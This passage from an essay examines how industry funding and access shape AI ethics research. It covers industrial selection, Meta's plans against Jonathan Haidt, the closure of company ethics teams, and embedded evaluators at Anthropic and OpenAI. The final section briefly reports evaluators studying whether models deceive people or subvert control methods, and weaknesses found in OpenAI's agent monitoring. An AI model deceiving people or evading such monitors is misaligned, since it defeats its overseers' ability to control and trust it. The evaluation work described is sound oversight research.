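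AI ethics researchers don't always need this kind of access. Anyone can question a public chatbot, for example, though not inspect its training data. Researchers who need a company's computers for large experiments depend on that company in much the same way as those who need its grants. The need for access explains why honest researchers accept ties to companies, but it doesn't make the ties harmless. Pasquale, the Abdallas, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues all want independent researchers to have access to company data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the European Union's Digital Services Act as a start and don't want to ban collaboration with companies.

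### How funding can shift a field of honest researchers

Both sides agree that most researchers with company funding are honest. Abdalla and Abdalla write that well-intentioned and skilled people do the vast majority of academic work, and O'Connor's critics told her that their friends at Meta are good researchers. But the honesty of individual researchers doesn't guarantee that the field is balanced. At a NeurIPS panel in 2020, the computer scientist Rediet Abebe said she would refuse Google's money. In remarks that VentureBeat quoted, she accepted that one person might keep funding separate from research, but argued that "in aggregate there's going to be an influence".

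Abebe expected researchers who share a funder to move gradually towards work that serves it. In 2017 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described another possibility, industrial selection, in which no researcher has to change direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply the idea to technology research. Researchers honestly prefer different questions and methods, and a company funds those whose approach tends to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. The funding helps them publish more and so win further grants and better jobs. Some become editors or reviewers and judge other people's work by their own standards. New researchers then copy the designs of the studies they read most often.

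Suppose 100 researchers study software that screens job applicants, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty of them test the software for statistical bias and usually conclude that a technical fix will do. The other 50 interview rejected applicants and usually conclude that employers shouldn't use the software. A company that sells the software then gives grants to 25 researchers in the first group, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The first group now publishes 100 papers a year (75 from the researchers with grants and 25 from the others), while the second still publishes 50.

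Suppose this two-to-one ratio lasts while 30 researchers from each group retire. If universities fill the 60 posts in proportion to each approach's papers, they will hire 40 researchers who test software and 20 who interview applicants. The field will then have 60 researchers in the first group and 40 in the second. Even if the company stops its grants and everyone goes back to one paper a year, the first group will publish 60 papers a year and the second 40. This shift doesn't require anyone to change their mind or write anything they don't believe, and it would happen even if all 25 grant recipients disclosed their funding in every paper.

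The best-known real case comes from heart medicine. Drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that two such drugs raised the death rate among patients who had survived a heart attack.

It is unclear whether anything similar has happened in AI ethics. Nobody has shown that real technology companies fund only one approach or double its output, as the invented company does. The Abdallas recorded who had received grants but not which approach they took. Public and non-profit money may also limit the effect, since Gnewuch and Ruas found that it supports far more papers at leading AI conferences than industry money does. Public funders have preferences too, but they don't usually lose sales when a study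 finds that hiring software is unfair.

The Abdallas admit that their analogy works by stirring up emotion, and they defend it. They wanted to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco money because early readers had been defensive and couldn't see how funding might sway research. Readers engaged more critically with the argument once the brothers brought up tobacco. This may be a good tactic, but the same gut reaction can make a weak parallel look convincing, such as the one between Project Whitecoat and Eric Schmidt's request for names. A comparison with medicine, such as the heart drugs, would have been calmer. Drugs do a great deal of good, and most of the people who test them are honest. Even so, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that studies funded by drug and device makers routinely find their products more effective than other studies do.

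### Evidence of intent

Lawsuits revealed what the tobacco companies intended, but Abdalla and Abdalla wrote in 2021 that no lawsuit had exposed technology companies' files in the same way. They did have one insider's account, from a former employee in Google's policy and public relations department who described personally using a professor to influence policy, although Google had denied that policy influence drove its academic collaborations. Williams mentions a leaked document from October 2020 in which Google planned to use "academic allies" against European plans to increase competition in digital advertising. Both examples concern lobbying rather than AI ethics.

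In October 2026, a lawsuit in a federal court in California opened some of Meta's files. The plaintiffs allege that the company's addictive products harm minors. According to O'Connor, Meta had included lawyers in risky internal correspondence so that it could claim legal privilege, but the judge rejected the claim. The files concern social media research at one company, not the funding of AI ethics.

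Some of the Meta documents are about Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health among teenagers and wants to ban it for children under 16. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that Meta set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt and "turn against" him. *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten*, by the Belgian education writer Pedro De Bruyckere (2026), summarises The Guardian's report on notes from meetings on 7 and 8 March 2023. At those meetings, employees discussed a "whisper strategy" to set other academics against Haidt and so reduce his credibility in the media. It is unclear whether Meta carried out all these plans.

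Auerbach (2026), in *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*, quotes a question about academics, apparently from Curtiss Cobb, then a vice-president of research at Meta: "Can’t co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" Someone at the meetings also hoped to get "Gellman" to write "a take-down piece". "Gellman" is presumably Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who had criticised Haidt's research.

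Gelman confirmed he had once received research funding from Facebook, but said nobody at the company had ever contacted him about Haidt. He called the plans "absolutely horrible". Candice Odgers, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who has also criticised Haidt, said Meta had never approached her to shape her public statements. She was responding to an article in The Times that she thought implied otherwise. In *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, Nick Heer (2026) found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, the social media researcher danah boyd (2026) complains that people now doubt the sincerity of scholars who knew nothing about Meta's plans.

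Under the Abdallas' rules, Gelman would count as a professor with direct funding from Big Tech. But Meta's employees probably thought of him because he had already criticised Haidt, which looks more like industrial selection than bribery. Cobb's apparent remark also doesn't fit the idea that Meta could rely on academics it had paid, because whoever made it seems to have thought academics would help only if something made them angry enough.

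Meta's plans for the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the American government, resemble the tobacco council more closely. O'Connor writes that Meta wanted to "get credit" for proposing an assessment of social media and young people's mental health, and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If it couldn't influence the Academies enough, it would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". This is direct evidence, of a kind the Abdallas didn't have, that a technology company meant to steer outside research away from its products. It doesn't show that the Academies went along with the plan.

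The files also show that Meta's own researchers complained that its lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health. One response was to ask whether the lawyers would approve a study of only positive outcomes. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees had earlier alleged to Congress that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect data on children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

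## Closures of company ethics teams and the case for independent funding

Lawyers could stop Meta's researchers from studying young people's mental health because those researchers worked for Meta. Several technology companies have also employed people to study the harms of AI, and many of these employees have lost their jobs or moved to product teams since the Abdallas posted their preprint in September 2020.

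### From Google in 2020 to OpenAI in 2026

The best-known case came less than three months after the preprint. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper with colleagues and linguists at the University of Washington on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In November 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She wrote that she would agree a date for leaving unless Google met certain conditions, including saying who had reviewed the paper. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in a message to an internal email list. On 2 December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

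Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had set conditions for staying that the company wouldn't meet. He said the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before their deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions, but "fired" seems the fairer word because she had proposed to discuss a leaving date, and the manager who immediately ended her employment also cited her message to the email list. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell too, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

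Other companies later closed whole teams:

| Date | Team | What the company did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Disbanded a team of about two dozen | The work would continue in teams for specific issues |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine learning ethics | Laid off nearly everyone, a week after Elon Musk bought the company | Musk said Twitter was losing over $4 million a day |
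| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Laid off the last seven members of a team that once had about 30 | It had added responsible AI staff elsewhere |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Moved most members to generative AI products | They would be closer to product development |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Dissolved the team after both its leaders resigned | Other research groups would take on the work |
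| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Disbanded the team as its head, Miles Brundage, left | Members would join other teams |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Reassigned its six or seven members | Routine reorganisation |

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of Meta's first closure, and The Information broke the news of its second. The newsletter Platformer reported the Microsoft layoffs and OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation. OpenAI's teams worked mainly on the risks of very capable future systems and on the company's mission, so they were not quite ethics teams in the sense that Twitter's was.

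"Closure" also covers quite different events. Musk fired about half of Twitter's workforce, and nothing suggests that he singled out the ethics team. Microsoft cut the team that helped designers apply its rules but kept the central Office of Responsible AI, which writes them. Meta mostly moved staff to other teams. Staff who join a product team may have more effect on the product, but they also report to a manager responsible for shipping it.

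Companies and their employees sometimes give different accounts of these closures. Platformer obtained a recording of a 2022 meeting at which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, explained an earlier cut to the ethics team. He said there was heavy pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

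A company can also restrict research without closing a team. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of its economic research. The pressure Cunningham described resembles that in Google's "positive tone" documents from five years earlier.

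### Employees and grant holders

These events show how much control companies have over employees, which differs from the influence of grants on professors. Google can fire an employee or keep their name off a paper, but the most it can do to a professor with a Google grant is stop the funding. For example, some of the Google authors took their names off Gebru's paper, but Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, did not need Google's permission. She and Gebru published it at FAccT in March 2021, with Mitchell listed under a thinly disguised name.

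Gebru's departure therefore does little to confirm the Abdallas' claim that company grants shift academics' research questions, and they don't use it as evidence. Their final version appeared five months after she left and doesn't mention her, although they had time to add the "positive tone" story.

The firings led some academics to reject Google's money. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021. That same month, Luke Stark, a professor at Western University in Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google award in protest. Researchers also rejected tobacco money, on a far larger scale, once they learned how the companies had behaved.

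The closures show that ethics work inside a company lasts only as long as the company wants it. Twitter's team had been unusually frank. In 2021, two of its members presented research showing that the platform's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. A year later, a new owner ended the team within days of taking over. The quality of the team's work did not protect it, and nobody outside the company had any say in the decision.

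### Why close a team that helps the company's image?

The closures also count against the view that the teams were ethics washing, meaning ethics work that a company uses to look responsible and avoid regulation without changing its conduct. If Microsoft and Meta needed the teams for their image, it is odd that they closed them and accepted the bad press. By contrast, the cigarette companies kept the Council for Tobacco Research for 44 years, until a legal settlement forced them to dissolve it.

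Companies may have had less need to look responsible because governments had become less likely to regulate them. This explanation fits the United States from January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, but it doesn't fit Microsoft and Meta in 2023. ChatGPT had just made AI a political subject, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, so a company that wanted to look responsible had more reason than before to keep its ethics team.

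Another answer is that a team stops helping the company's image once it criticises the company in public. This fits Google well, which fired the two leaders of its Ethical AI team and then announced in May 2021 that it would double its AI ethics staff to 200. A company might also find cheaper ways to look responsible, such as a policy office or grants to outsiders. That would be important for the Abdallas' argument, because grants to professors could then replace in-house teams. But nobody has shown that any of these companies increased its grants when it closed a team.

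The simplest explanation for Microsoft's closure of its ethics team is that executives valued the work until it threatened to slow down an important product. They may have been sincere when they set up the team. This explanation fits the Abdallas' general view, that incentives do the damage whatever anyone intends, better than the idea that the team was a public relations plan. If it is right, such teams can't be relied on to check important products, which most need checking.

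### Later uses of the paper

Researchers have mostly used *The Grey Hoodie Project* to argue about who should produce evidence on AI. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft drew on it in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022). They criticised a paper that FAccT had accepted, an audit of pymetrics' hiring software. Pymetrics had paid for the audit, and some of its employees were co-authors. The authors disclosed both facts, but Young and her colleagues thought disclosure wasn't enough and asked the conference to find stronger ways of handling conflicts of interest.

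*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, extends the argument to legislation, in response to politicians and researchers who want governments to wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI. Casper and his colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because the companies that regulation would affect do or fund so much of the research. To support this, they reprint the Abdallas' figures and the opening passage of their paper, where the Abdallas ask readers to imagine a health conference paid for by Big Tobacco. They then describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which industries kept calling for more research to prevent action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

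The main AI example in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is a 2024 article that called for "science- and evidence-based" policy. According to the paper, five of the article's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later gained a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", without specifying which. Someone who works for Meta can sincerely want better evidence, and none of these affiliations was secret, but a legislator who read the article would have had to look up all 17 authors to find them.

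The Abdallas' figures support this argument less than their prominence suggests, because they can't show that the money changed any findings. The caption in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also refers to Big Tech's "anti-regulatory influences" on AI research as though they were established, but the count leaves that question open. The policy conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. Casper and his colleagues want governments to begin with rules that bring out information about AI's risks, and such rules would be useful even if every professor were unbiased.

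### Separating the money from the research

Abdalla and Abdalla offer a few steps towards the financial independence they want for researchers:

- Every researcher would post their complete funding record online, along with all past affiliations.
- Every university would publish its position on whether Big Tech may fund researchers directly, and whether the answer should vary by department or research area.
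- AI ethics research would have its own, stricter code of ethics and operation, separate from the traditional computer science department. Companies could continue to fund technical work there.
- Computer scientists would actively seek out people who disagree with them.

The Grey Hoodie Project also asks whether companies should be allowed to give only to national funding bodies or whole departments, not to individual researchers. This unanswered question is the closest the paper comes to proposing a common pool of industry money.

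The brothers see disclosure as a first step that only tells people a problem exists. Following the bioethicist Daniel Goldberg, they prefer sequestration, which means "eliminating or at least severely curtailing" ties between an industry and the professionals who judge its effects. They reason that if funding affects researchers without their noticing, a researcher who declares a grant remains just as biased, and readers can't tell how much to discount the findings.

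Disclosing a conflict of interest may even increase bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. The result may not fully apply to professors writing papers, who have reputations to protect and reviewers to satisfy.

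Still, the brothers needed public funding records to do their count. Full records would also let someone compare the findings of funded and unfunded AI ethics papers. Disclosure is therefore worth having as a way to find out whether the field needs sequestration.

If universities applied sequestration strictly and excluded anyone with a past tie to Big Tech, they would lose most of the people who now do ethics research in the departments the Abdallas examined. At least 32 of the 49 ethics faculty in their count had some tie. The rule would also exclude Mohamed Abdalla, who once interned at Google. A rule against current funding would be much milder, but the count doesn't include dates, so nobody can use it to work out how many professors such a rule would affect.

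Company money may be easier to replace than access to company systems. Gnewuch and Ruas's study of AI conferences found that companies funded about a tenth of papers and public or non-profit bodies about half. If papers cost the same whoever pays, public and non-profit funders would need to spend about a fifth more to take over the companies' share. This rough figure is probably too low because it leaves out the free computing that companies provide. For access, Abdalla and Abdalla rely on legislation that would force companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics, so strict sequestration should come after such a law.

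If AI ethics moved out of computer science departments, ethicists would see less of the colleagues who know how the systems work, and students who build those systems would meet fewer people who question them. This is hard to reconcile with the brothers' wish for computer scientists to hear more disagreement. The move would also give limited protection, because a company can put pressure on a university through any department it funds. For example, a law faculty lost its conference money from Imperial Tobacco.

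A common pool would stop a company from rewarding a particular professor, but only if the companies don't run it. The tobacco council pooled several companies' money and had a board of respected scientists, but the industry's lawyers still steered it. A national funding body is a better choice. Amazon and the American government's National Science Foundation (NSF) tried something like this in 2019 by jointly funding a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. The NSF alone chose the winners. Abdalla and Abdalla list the programme among the companies' responses to bad publicity, although it resembles the arrangement they suggest later in the same paper. The two descriptions may both be right, since Amazon got good publicity and a say in the subject even though it couldn't pick the researchers.

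Foundations are another source of funding. A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Her work no longer depended on Google's money, but foundations have their own preferences, and some of the largest donors to AI research, such as Eric Schmidt, made their fortunes in technology.

### Evaluators inside the companies

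In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices to look for dangerous behaviour by AI models, such as deceiving people or evading control. This covers only part of AI ethics as the Abdallas define it, and no company has brought in evaluators to consider whether the police should use its products. But the evaluators depend on the companies they judge for access and sometimes for money, which is the kind of dependence that worries the brothers.

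Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove material in certain categories, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Google's researchers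 lacked this safeguard when the company reviewed their papers.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

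Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report would probably keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the organisations OpenAI chose and welcomes the pilot,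 but finds that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

Anthropic says it will directly fund the work of its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although it also says the money ought to come from a pool or from government (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's billion, that would be about $200 million a year for a firm with annual revenue of around $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose it. Their business relationship is a bigger worry. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool and advises other businesses on how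 to adopt AI.

METR is better placed. It has not charged AI companies for its evaluations in the past, though it has accepted free access to their models. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire, by contrast, took investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Google once dismissed a critical report because Oracle had funded the group behind it, and OpenAI could dismiss an unwelcome report from Goodfire on the same grounds.

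Dependence on access has not kept evaluators from publishing unwelcome findings so far. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Still, the companies choose which evaluators to invite and whether to invite them back. If they renew the agreements they find most comfortable, the field of evaluators could change by industrial selection, as an academic field can, even if no evaluator softens a report.

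EconoTimes reports that Anthropic compares METR's team with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the current arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But bank supervision does offer a better model for using industry money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets its income mainly from fees that those banks must pay. No bank can choose its examiner or withhold the fee after a bad report. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including how to fund them.
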